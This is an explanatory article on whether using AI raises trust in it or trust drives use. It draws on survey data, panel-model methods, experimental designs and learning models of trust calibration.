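# Does using AI make people trust it, or does trust lead them to use it?

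## What are trust in AI and use of AI, and how closely do they go together?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's expectation that an AI system will do what they need, even though it could fail. Use of AI is how often, and for how many tasks, a person turns to it. Pollsters now measure both regularly, and they keep finding that people who use AI trust it more than people who do not. Using a chatbot may persuade people that it works, or people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to start using it. Some other difference between the two groups may also explain both their trust and their use. Governments and AI companies read these polls to judge whether the public accepts the technology, and what the results mean for them depends on the cause.

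### One question about a medicine

Suppose a woman with high blood pressure has a headache and asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her usual tablets. Asking is use, and her expectation that the answer will be right is trust, because she would bear the harm if it were wrong. If she then takes the ibuprofen because the chatbot said she could, that is *reliance*, which means acting on what AI produces, with or without checking it.

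The distinction between trust as an attitude and use as a behaviour comes from older research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude held "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability", and reliance as something people do. In their account, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine and intend to switch it on, but never do so because time is short or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

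*Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the system is for the task at hand. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See also describe poor resolution, where large differences in a system's capability make only small differences to a person's trust. The woman's trust would have poor resolution if a chatbot handled a question about ibuprofen well and one about a rare drug combination badly, and she trusted it about equally on both.

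A trust score therefore gives little information about whether people rely on AI at the right moments. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this directly by checking whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. They argue that counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough, since a person who agrees may have known the answer already. Lowering trust does not necessarily improve reliance either. The health-information study *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) warns that people who lose trust may avoid the tool even where it would have helped them.

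*Oversight* means checking, correcting or stopping AI, whether a user, an organisation or a government does it. The woman oversees the chatbot in a small way when she rings her pharmacist before swallowing the pill. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, formally requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that the people in charge can understand their limits, spot malfunctions, override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output automatically.

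### Using without trusting, and trusting without using

KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March on AI and health. Among the 29% who had asked an AI tool about their physical health in the past year, 69% trusted such tools at least a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of everyone else. This means about 20% of all adults had asked and trusted the tools, another 9% had asked without much trust, and about 13% trusted the tools but had not asked. So roughly two in five of the Americans who trusted AI on health had not asked it about their physical health in the past year.

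The reasons people gave KFF for using AI for health advice help explain the 9%. Among those who had used it, 65% said a major reason was getting information quickly, and 19% said a major reason was the cost of seeing a provider. Only 18% said a major reason was that they thought the information was as reliable as a provider's. KFF also found that 58% of those who asked about physical health followed up with a doctor, though they may have done so either to check the AI's advice or just as the next step in getting treated.

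The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports a similar mismatch. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, 51% of Americans used AI for research, while 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time. At least 30% of Americans therefore used AI for research without trusting its information most of the time.

In think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted human teaching assistants more than AI but went to AI more, because they feared looking incompetent in front of a person. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but could check it privately, "so I use it way more than I probably should". Interviews with a group of students cannot show how common this is, but they do show that privacy and convenience can lead people to use AI even when they trust a human more.

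### Four things people may mean by trusting AI

The woman with the headache might trust this particular answer because ibuprofen is a common drug. Trusting the chatbot across all the questions she might ask it is a broader judgment. She might trust the chatbot but not trust the company behind it with her medical history. She might also trust all three and still expect AI to harm society. Polls on "trust in AI" ask about any of these.

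*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half used chatbots. About six in ten lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and four in ten expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years. Adults under 30 were especially likely to use AI, but they were also more likely than older adults to expect a negative effect on society. Anyone comparing age groups on that question would conclude that higher use goes with lower trust.

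People do not always keep the four apart. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school for *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*. Generative AI produces text or images, and includes chatbots. One participant distinguished between outputs, trusting AI for practical work but distrusting news that AI had written. Another distrusted generative AI in general because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission. A survey would record this complaint about companies as low trust in the product.

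### The pattern

Most of the available figures come from *cross-sectional surveys*, in which each person answers once, so they cannot show whether trust or use changed first. In a *panel survey*, the same people answer several times. Pew draws its respondents from a standing pool that it calls a panel, but the figures above come from a single round of questions, so they are cross-sectional.

The widest recent comparison of users and non-users comes from the Digital News Report, an annual survey of news habits. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of this year's edition, 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of people overall. The overall figure is close to the non-users' figure because only 10% of people get news from chatbots weekly. Non-users who trust chatbot news therefore outnumber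 users who trust it by roughly three to one.

The same pattern holds across countries: where more people trust chatbots for news, more people use them for news. The Reuters Institute found this relationship considerably stronger than the equivalent one for social media. It attributes the difference to people choosing to ask a chatbot for news, whereas on social media they often run into news by accident, whether or not they trust it. Comparisons between countries need some care, though, because the online samples in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa represent only younger English-speakers, according to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology*. Younger people use chatbots for news more, so these samples may overstate use in those countries, and possibly trust as well.

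The link also holds when researchers measure trust with a set of questions and use by its frequency. Lai and colleagues surveyed 934 Chinese adults in December 2025, all of whom had heard of generative AI. Their ten-item scale covers trust in what the system can do (instrumental), trust in its warmth and social competence (relational), and trust that depends on explanations and sources (transparency-grounded). Among people alike in age, gender, education, employment, place of residence and years online, those one standard deviation higher on the combined trust score were about 0.31 standard deviations higher on frequency of use (β = 0.308). Trust accounted for about 9% of the variation in how often people used AI.

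When Lai and colleagues entered the three parts together, the association between transparency-grounded trust and use turned negative. Among people with equal scores on the other two parts, those who scored higher on this one used AI less often and for fewer purposes. A likely reason is the wording of the items, such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs." Someone can agree with that because they value explanations, or because they do not trust the tools as they are. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the conditional wording may draw a different kind of response. If it does, their combined score partly measures reservations, and 0.308 may understate how closely confidence in the tools goes with use. They ran the survey in two waves, but with different people in each, so it cannot show whether trust or use moved first.

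*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a different scale and found a somewhat stronger link, a correlation of 0.44 between trust and frequency of use among 1,426 people in China and the United States. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) The study screened out people who had never used generative AI, so the link exists among users as well as between users and non-users. KFF's figures imply a correlation of about 0.5. Those for chatbot news imply only about 0.2, mainly because trust differs less between users and non-users there (27 points against 51), and partly because fewer people use chatbots for news. In all of these surveys, people reported their own use and trust in one sitting, so a general enthusiasm for AI could colour both answers. Trust and use are moderately linked, but most of the variation in use is unrelated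 to measured trust.

### Five explanations

Pollsters disagree about whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. The Reuters Institute describes trust as a factor in who takes up chatbots. In a June follow-up poll, KFF (2026) describes trust in AI health information as "largely predicated on use". Researchers at Rutgers University found that 82% of daily users say they understand the basics of AI, against 59% of all adults, although the two groups scored almost the same (49% and 48%) on a set of 12 statements about it. The researcher Ognyanova comments in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* that "use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". She may well be right, but each of these interpretations rests on comparing groups at one moment, and at least five explanations would produce the same gap.

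1. Trust leads to use. People who expect good answers try chatbots and keep going back. The gap was there before anyone asked a first question, which researchers call *selection*.
2. Use leads to trust. The woman's pharmacist confirms what the chatbot told her, and next time she expects more of it.
3. Both happen at once. A little trust gets her to ask, a good answer raises her trust, and she asks more often. Small differences between people at the start could grow large this way.
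4. A common cause raises both. Interest in technology is the obvious candidate, and six in ten of Pew's non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for staying away. Self-rated knowledge of AI is another. In the Chinese survey it went with trust far more closely (β = 0.690) than frequency of use did.
5. People with bad experiences leave the pool of users. Take ten users, five of whom trust the chatbot. If three of the five doubters give up, five of the remaining seven trust it, and trust among users has risen from 50% to 71% without anyone changing their mind. This is a *composition effect*. Bad answers may have caused the doubts in the first place, in which case use lowered trust and the gap between users and non-users widened all the same.

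Several of these could be true at once. Telling them apart takes experiments, studies that follow the same people over time, or outside events that change some people's use of AI but not others'.

A government that expects opposition to AI to fade as more people try it is assuming that the second or third explanation is right. If the first or fourth is closer to the truth, people who have not yet started using AI differ from those who have, and current users' views are a poor guide to what theirs will be. About seven in ten non-users in Pew's survey thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. If the fifth explanation matters much, a company that surveys only its current customers will miss those who left because its product failed them.

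The question also matters for safety, because Article 14 depends on human overseers staying alert to a system's mistakes, and many of them will use that system every working day. If use raises trust whether or not the system deserves it, overseers will become less alert as they do the job. If wary people stay wary however much they use AI, an organisation's choice of overseers matters more than how long they have worked with the system.

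## What evidence could show which one causes the other?

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar student surveys. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. The 75 who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it 3.43 out of 5 on average, against 2.85 for the 40 who used it less, and Bouyzourn and Birch wrote that "frequent use increased trust". Hu (2026), in *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students*, surveyed 450 students at Chinese universities, all of whom had used ChatGPT, and treated trust as leading to use. Among students with similar AI literacy and academic confidence, those one standard deviation higher on trust were 0.31 standard deviations higher on continued use, a measure that combined how much they used ChatGPT and how much they intended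 to use it.

Both studies questioned each student once, so the researchers had to choose whether to place trust or use first. Bouyzourn and Birch treated trust as the outcome, and Hu treated use as the outcome. Hu acknowledges that the order is an assumption. To check another part of the model, Hu placed academic confidence before trust instead of after it, and the two versions fitted almost equally well (0.984 against 0.987 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit).

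Bouyzourn and Birch also interviewed four students, who could at least describe change over time. One checked ChatGPT's answers, found them "accurate or close enough", and came to trust it more. Another trusted it at first to gather information, then looked up its references and found that they did not exist. Use seems to have changed both students' trust, in opposite directions. If such cases were equally common, the average effect of use on trust would be near zero, even though use greatly affected each person's trust.

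In *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) used a survey of 2,460 adults in China to model trust in AI as increasing how often people use it, and frequent use as making them more likely to delay seeing a doctor. They suspected a feedback loop between trust and delay, but recognised that a single survey could not identify one, so they simulated it. Each simulated person represented one respondent and adjusted their trust and use over 14 days by rules the researchers had chosen. The simulation shows what would happen if people followed those rules, but only data tracking people over time can show whether they do.

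### A correlation of 0.5 fits every explanation

Trust and continued use correlate at 0.50 in Hu's data, about the figure that KFF's health poll implies, so 0.5 is a realistic number to work with. If trust and use are both measured in standard deviations, each of these would produce it:

- Trust causes use: Use = 0.5 × Trust + other influences.
- Use causes trust: Trust = 0.5 × Use + other influences.
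- A common cause, such as interest in technology, raises both: Trust = 0.71 × Interest + other influences, and Use = 0.71 × Interest + other influences. The correlation is 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5.
- Trust and use raise each other: Trust = 0.27 × Use + other influences, and Use = 0.27 × Trust + other influences. The correlation is (2 × 0.27) / (1 + 0.27²), which is again 0.5.

The "other influences" are unrelated to the named cause in the first three cases, and to each other in the last two.

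These explanations differ in what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose a campaign raised everyone's trust by one standard deviation and changed nothing else. Use would rise by half a standard deviation if trust causes use, and by about a quarter if each raises the other. It would not rise at all if use causes trust or if interest drives both. A survey of a million people would estimate the 0.5 correlation very precisely but could not show which of these effects the campaign would have.

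### Asking the same people again

A panel adds the order of events. Each round of questions is a wave, and the standard way to analyse two variables over several waves is the *cross-lagged model*. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, cites a review of 270 articles in medical and psychology journals, in which over 90% of the models used to study two-way influence were of this kind. For trust and use, it consists of two equations:

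Trust₂ = a + b × Trust₁ + c × Use₁ + error

Use₂ = f + g × Use₁ + h × Trust₁ + error

The subscripts give the wave. If two people have equal trust at wave 1 but one uses AI one unit more, c is how much higher that person's predicted trust is at wave 2. Likewise, if two people have equal use at wave 1 but one has one unit more trust, h is how much higher that person's predicted use is at wave 2. Researchers who find a clearly positive c and an h near zero usually conclude that use leads to trust.

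The terms b × Trust₁ and g × Use₁ account for people's tendency to stay as they are. Someone who trusts AI in March probably trusts it in September. Since trust and use are correlated in March, use in March will correlate with trust in September even if it has no effect on it. Comparing people who began with equal trust should remove that correlation.

### How the model produces a false effect

It removes only part of it. Suppose interest in technology is a fixed trait that raises both trust and use, and neither affects the other. Suppose also that every correlation is 0.5: between trust and use at the same wave, between trust at one wave and use at the other, and between each variable and itself six months later. When all variables are in standard deviations, the formula for c is

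c = (r[Use₁, Trust₂] − r[Use₁, Trust₁] × r[Trust₁, Trust₂]) / (1 − r[Use₁, Trust₁]²)

where r is the correlation between the two variables in brackets. Putting in 0.5 everywhere gives (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), which simplifies to 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. By symmetry, h is 0.33 too. An analyst would report that trust and use reinforce each other, in a world where neither does anything to the other. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive prospective associations between maternal emotional expressiveness and children’s callous-unemotional traits*, use a common cause that yields the same false 0.33 to warn psychologists about the method.

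The error arises because one trust score is only a rough measure of a person's underlying interest, since mood or a bad answer the day before can affect it. Suppose two people have average trust scores at wave 1, but one uses AI an average amount and the other uses it one standard deviation more. The heavier user's behavior suggests that her interest is greater than her trust score implied, so the score was probably low by chance. Chance is unlikely to lower it again at wave 2, so people like her score a third of a standard deviation higher on average. This rise appears in the model as an effect of their AI use.

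Surveying more people makes this worse, because the false effect then looks more certain. With 1,000 people, an estimate of 0.33 would lie about eleven standard errors from zero, far beyond the two that researchers usually require.

Sorjonen, Melin and Melin recommend analysing the change in the outcome in three ways. In the example above, people who use AI more show the false rise in trust of 0.33 when matched with others on trust at wave 1, but a fall of 0.33 when matched on trust at wave 2. Without matching, use has no relation to the change in trust. If the effect were real, the three results should agree more closely. When the researchers applied the three analyses to correlations from a published study of mothers and children, the results again differed in direction, and the pooled effects did not differ significantly from zero. They add that this does not prove there was no effect.

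False effects of this kind are common. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects*, a preprint, applies the model to randomly chosen pairs of variables from a large panel, each pair with a correlation between 0.20 and 0.70. Significant "causal" effects appeared in 98% of the pairs, and the typical effect was larger than in published research. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, found in simulations that the model can also understate real effects. Most correlations between trust and use in current surveys fall between 0.20 and 0.70, so a significant result from the plain model is very weak evidence for either direction.

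### Separating people from their changes

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, proposed a remedy, now known as the *random-intercept* version. It first divides each score into parts:

Trust at a wave = everyone's average at that wave + the person's usual difference from the average + the person's deviation at that wave

Use is divided in the same way, and the cross-lagged equations then apply only to the deviations. The question becomes whether a person who used AI more than usual *for them* at one wave trusts it more than usual for them at the next, rather than whether people who use AI a lot later trust it more than other people do. In the worked example, differences between people's usual levels account for the whole influence of interest, so the deviations in trust and use are unrelated and c falls from 0.33 to zero.

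Two variables can be related one way across people and the opposite way within one person. Usami gives the example that people who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks, yet a bout of intense exercise can trigger one. Similarly, frequent users of AI could trust it more than others do, while a person's own trust falls after a month of unusually heavy use because they ran into more mistakes. According to Usami, the plain and random-intercept models often give different results about which variable comes first, how large the effect is, and whether it is positive or negative.

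The random-intercept version needs at least three waves. Two waves of two variables give 10 variances and covariances, too few to estimate the model's 13 unknown quantities. Three waves give 21 for 20 unknowns, only one more than needed, and *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* (2026) cites a warning from earlier work that estimates from small samples are unstable with fewer than four waves.

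The model also cannot remove a common cause that changes over time. Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, ran 960 simulations in which neither variable affected the other. The random-intercept model still produced positive effects whenever an outside influence changed both variables at once and partly lasted until the next wave. A news story that changed everyone's trust equally would not create a false effect, because it would only shift the wave's average. An event that reaches only some people could. If an employer gives one department a chatbot and a training course, both use and trust may rise there and stay higher.

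An event that affects both AI use and trust can also be misleading if it affects one sooner than the other. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, give the example of a party that makes someone talkative at once but may lift their mood over several days, so that talking seems to cause the later happiness. Similarly, a training course that raised use the same week and trust over several months would make use look like the cause of trust.

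The gap between waves and the length of the panel matter too. If a wrong answer about a medicine lowers a woman's trust that afternoon and she has mostly forgotten it by the weekend, a panel with waves six months apart will miss the effect. A one-year panel will miss an effect that takes years to build. Rohrer and Murayama point out that these models usually cannot estimate immediate and delayed effects together, so researchers have to decide beforehand which they are looking for.

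*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a direct reply to Lucas, disputes that the random-intercept version should be the default. One reason for caution is that the model sets aside any influence that had already settled before the panel began. If two years of daily use had permanently raised someone's trust by wave 1, the model would count that rise as part of the person's usual level, and a real effect of use would disappear along with the influence of interest.

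### When the answer depends on the question asked

A panel study of chatbots and loneliness shows that the choice of question can matter as much as the choice of statistical model. Folk and Dunn, in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four waves and 979 answered all four. In each wave, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially over the previous four months, such as for company or advice on life decisions.

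Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways in the same people over the same year, and the apparent direction of influence depended on the measure. With a single question about emotional isolation, influence seemed to run both ways: people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated at the next survey. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

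It isn't clear which result to believe. Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable, and when a score barely changes, there is little change for chatbot use to predict. The lack of a link from use to later scores on that measure could therefore mean that use does no harm, or that the measure changes too slowly to show it. A single question may pick up passing moods, which also respond to the outside events that bias panel models. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

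Trust raises the same difficulty, since the parts of Lai and colleagues' scale did not all relate to use in the same way. A panel study could find that using a chatbot raises trust in its answers but doesn't affect trust in the company that makes it. Researchers can avoid choosing a measure to fit their results by naming their main measure before they see any.

### Letting chance or circumstance decide

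The surest way to deal with common causes is to keep people's own inclinations from determining who uses AI or who trusts it. Researchers can attempt or approximate this with five study designs.

| Design | What separates the groups | Arrow it can test | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to use | Chance decides who uses AI | Use to trust | Assigned use resembles ordinary use, and people comply |
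| Random assignment of information | Chance decides who reads something that shifts trust | Trust to use | The information affects use only through trust |
| Encouragement design | Chance decides who gets an invitation to use AI | Use to trust | The invitation affects trust only through use |
| Natural experiment | An outside event reaches some people and not others | Either, depending on the event | Without the event, both groups would have changed alike |
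| Emulated trial | People choose, and researchers adjust for differences | Either | Researchers have measured every important common cause |

**Random assignment to use.** Rohrer and Murayama define a treatment's effect on one person as the difference between that person's outcomes with and without it. For AI, these outcomes would be a woman's trust if she uses a chatbot this month and her trust if she does not. Nobody can observe both. But if researchers randomly assign who uses the chatbot, the two groups will on average be alike in their interest in technology, their starting trust and everything the researchers did not think to measure. The difference between the groups' average trust at the end then estimates the average effect of use. It does not show whose trust rose and whose fell, so a group with equal numbers of the two kinds of student whom Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed could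 show no effect.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games for 10 minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant effect on social health or relationships. The same design with trust as the outcome would test whether using AI makes people trust it, because chance decides who uses it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a larger trial, with 981 people over four weeks, but varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and what they talked about. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial could compare kinds of use but not use with no use.

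Chatbots are now so common that it is harder to find people for a comparison group that doesn't use them. Researchers can ask current users to stop, but that measures the effect of stopping, which may not be the reverse of the effect of starting. Using a chatbot for ten minutes a day because a study requires it may also differ from using one out of need.

To test whether trust leads to use, researchers can show a randomly chosen half of their participants evidence about how reliable a chatbot is, then record how often each half uses it. If the evidence changes trust and use moves in the same direction, trust is a plausible cause. But people who read that a chatbot answers medical questions accurately also learn that they can ask it medical questions, and some might use it more for that reason alone, even if their trust hasn't changed. If the evidence doesn't change trust, the experiment can't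 show whether trust affects use.

**Encouragement designs.** Researchers often cannot make people use AI or forbid them to, but they can randomly choose whom to encourage. Suppose a company gives 1,000 randomly chosen employees a free subscription and an invitation to try it, and gives another 1,000 nothing. Three months later, 60% of the invited group use AI regularly, compared with 40% of the others. Average trust is 52 out of 100 in the invited group and 50 in the other. The invitation turned about 20 in every 100 people into regular users. If it changed trust only by getting them to use AI, those 20 account for the whole 2-point difference, so using AI raised their trust by an average of about 10 points (2 / 0.20).

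Comparing users with non-users within the invited group would lose the advantage, because each employee chose whether to accept. The comparison has to be between everyone who was invited and everyone who was not. The 10 points also apply only to people whom an invitation could sway, not to enthusiasts who would have used AI anyway or people who refused it even when it was free. The calculation also assumes that the invitation discouraged nobody from using AI. Its weakest point is probably that the invitation itself could raise trust, because employees may take it as a sign that their employer considers the tool safe and trust it more without ever opening it.

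**Natural experiments.** Sometimes an outside event changes AI use for some people and not others, much as an experiment would. ChatGPT is not officially available in mainland China, and the students in Hu's study reached it through virtual private networks or relay services. If a relay service failed at some universities and not others, use would drop at the affected ones for reasons unrelated to students' attitudes, and researchers could compare how trust changed at each. They could also test whether trust affects use by comparing regions after a scandal about a chatbot's errors made the news in only one. A government block would be harder to interpret than a technical failure, because students might take it as a warning and lose trust even if they kept using the tool.

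Many events can't help answer this question because they reach everyone at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a major AI model in early 2025, while Cai and colleagues were running their survey. They analysed the answers from before and after 1 February separately to check whether the associations they had found held. This was a sensible precaution, but it could not isolate the release's effect on trust, because different people answered in each period and no group had missed the news.

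**Emulated trials.** When nobody can run the experiment, researchers can write down the trial they would have liked to run and imitate it with existing panel data. They pick people who would have qualified, group them by what they did, and adjust for differences between the groups at the start. Research on AI and depression provides a useful pair of studies. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used a one-time survey of 20,847 people and found that more frequent users of AI had modestly more depressive symptoms, according to HealthDay's *Greater generative AI use tied to more depressive symptoms* (2026).

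Many of the same researchers then studied the question using three waves of survey data. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026) compared people who used AI at least several times a week with people who used it less, and followed both groups' scores on a standard depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. Frequent users ended 0.18 points lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. A small harmful effect would still fit within that interval. In HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*, the researchers are quoted as suggesting that the earlier association "may have arisen from confounding", meaning that common causes may have produced it. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the first wave returned for the follow-up,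 so the result also depends on how well the statistical weights made up for the 84% who left.

Researchers could use survey data to emulate a trial, comparing people who started with the same trust, age, job and interest in technology but used AI different amounts, then measuring their trust a few months later. To test the other direction, they could compare people who started with the same AI use but different levels of trust, then measure their later use. Either version would adjust only for what the questionnaire covered. If it left out whether someone's employer was about to introduce AI, and that change raised both use and trust, one would still appear to cause the other.

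## How can use and trust feed each other?

If trust leads people to use AI, and using it changes their trust, the two effects form a loop. The woman with the headache asks her chatbot about ibuprofen, and the answer makes her trust the next one slightly more or slightly less. Her brother expects nonsense, so he never asks and never sees an answer that might change his mind. Over a few months, their levels of trust could become very different, even though each has responded sensibly to what they have seen.

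### The loop in numbers

A simple learning rule describes how experience changes trust:

New trust = old trust + α × (outcome − old trust)

Trust here is the share of answers a person expects to be right, from 0 to 1. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far trust moves towards the latest outcome. At α = 0.1, it moves a tenth of the way. The rule applies only when the person uses the tool, because otherwise there is no outcome to learn from.

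Suppose a chatbot answers correctly 90% of the time, people use it only if their trust is above 0.6, and α is 0.1. The woman's trust starts at 0.8. A right answer raises it to 0.82 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.72. Her first question raises it by 0.01 on average, and later questions raise it by less as it nears 0.9. After n questions it averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.89 after 20. Her brother's trust starts at 0.5, so he never asks and it doesn't change.

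The gap between the woman's trust and her brother's grows from 0.30 to 0.39. A pollster who surveyed them only after the 20 questions would see just the 0.39 gap, of which 0.30 came from selection and 0.09 from use. The woman's trust is now close to the chatbot's real reliability, while her brother's is 0.4 too low.

| Average trust after this many occasions to ask | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
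| Starts at 0.8, notices every error | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Starts at 0.8, misses half the errors | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Starts at 0.5, free to choose | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Starts at 0.5, has to use it at work | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

If the brother's employer made him use the chatbot (bottom row), his trust would average 0.61 after three questions, and he would probably keep using it by choice.

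### What experience does to trust

The learning rate of 0.1 is an assumption, but it can be checked against data. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each worked through 30 problems in grammar, travel planning and interpreting images. On each problem, participants saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67% of cases the estimate didn't change. When it did, it moved about 0.19 of the distance to the outcome. Averaged over all cases, the learning rate was roughly 0.06, or a little more because people changed their estimates more often after bigger surprises.

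So 0.1 is about the right size, but people's stated trust stays flat for long stretches and then jumps. Some of the flatness may come from the reporting, since people may not bother to enter a small change on a 100-point scale. But people whose estimates never moved did end up less accurate. On average, their estimates were 0.295 away from the AI's real accuracy at both the start and the end of a task, while other people's went from 0.305 away to 0.211.

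People may also learn at different speeds from good and bad answers. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fitted separate rates for the two. In a condition where the AI made confident mistakes, trust moved 0.46 of the way after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. In another condition the pattern reversed, with 0.14 after a wrong answer and 0.51 after a right one. Rates like these change where trust settles. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, trust (T) stops moving on average when the expected rise equals the expected fall:

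0.9 × 0.29 × (1 − T) = 0.1 × 0.46 × T

This gives T = 0.85, and reversing the rates gives 0.97. So someone who notices every error can still end up too wary or too confident.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 health professionals, most of them nurses, judged 21 short fictional cases. Each case came with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it from 1 to 7, and then learned whether it was right. They rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than right ones. Because they gave these ratings before learning the answer, the gap measures how well they could sense bad advice, not how much trust the AI lost by making an error. They still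 accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748).

The same study offers a rough test of the learning rule. More than half the advice was wrong and feedback followed every case, so trust should have fallen steadily. It did in one of the two sets of cases, by about 0.06 points per case, but not in the other. The reason isn't clear, because the sets differed in their cases and order of errors, and only one had a time limit. Choudhury and colleagues also found that a rating one point higher on one case went with a rating 0.27 points higher on the next. Experience may have carried over, but someone who simply gives high ratings would produce the same pattern. The plain cross-lagged model has the same problem.

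People who use AI outside the laboratory learn about more than its accuracy. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 27 young Swedes and Norwegians to use My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot, for four weeks, and surveyed them three times. Some became comfortable asking it things. Others grew more critical as they noticed its inaccuracies, its adverts or its vagueness about what happened to their data, and several planned to stop using it. People who treated it as a search tool were often disappointed, while those who treated it as company were more forgiving, so whether an answer counts as a success depends partly on what the person wanted. The participants came from the researchers' own networks and used My AI because the researchers asked them to, so the study can show use changing trust but not trust leading anyone to start.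 A sample of 27 is also too small to show which direction is more common, which would take larger panels that run for months.

Bad experiences also reduce people's willingness to use a tool again. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants saw an AI tool for drawing diagrams make one, three or five errors, then bid for the chance to use it to earn a reward. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the errors came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference, although failing at an easy one is arguably a worse sign.

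### Stopping too soon

The example so far has followed averages, which hide the effect of an unlucky start. Suppose everyone in a group starts with trust of 0.65 in the same chatbot. One in ten gets a wrong answer to the first question, drops to 0.585, and never asks again. Most of the others climb towards 0.9. Because some people have stopped asking, the group's average trust stays below about 0.87, although trust of 0.9 would be warranted.

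A survey of this group would find trusting users and distrustful non-users, with trust levels about 0.3 apart. The users and non-users did not differ at the start, so the whole gap comes from luck with early answers. The gap also overstates the average effect of trying the chatbot, which raised the whole group's trust by less than 0.22.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this pattern the *hot stove effect*. Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that jumps on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, but won't jump on a cold one either. People who repeat only what went well keep learning about the options they like and stop learning about the ones they don't. Someone who thinks too well of a chatbot therefore keeps using it and finds out, while someone who thinks too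 badly of it stops using it and doesn't discover the mistake.

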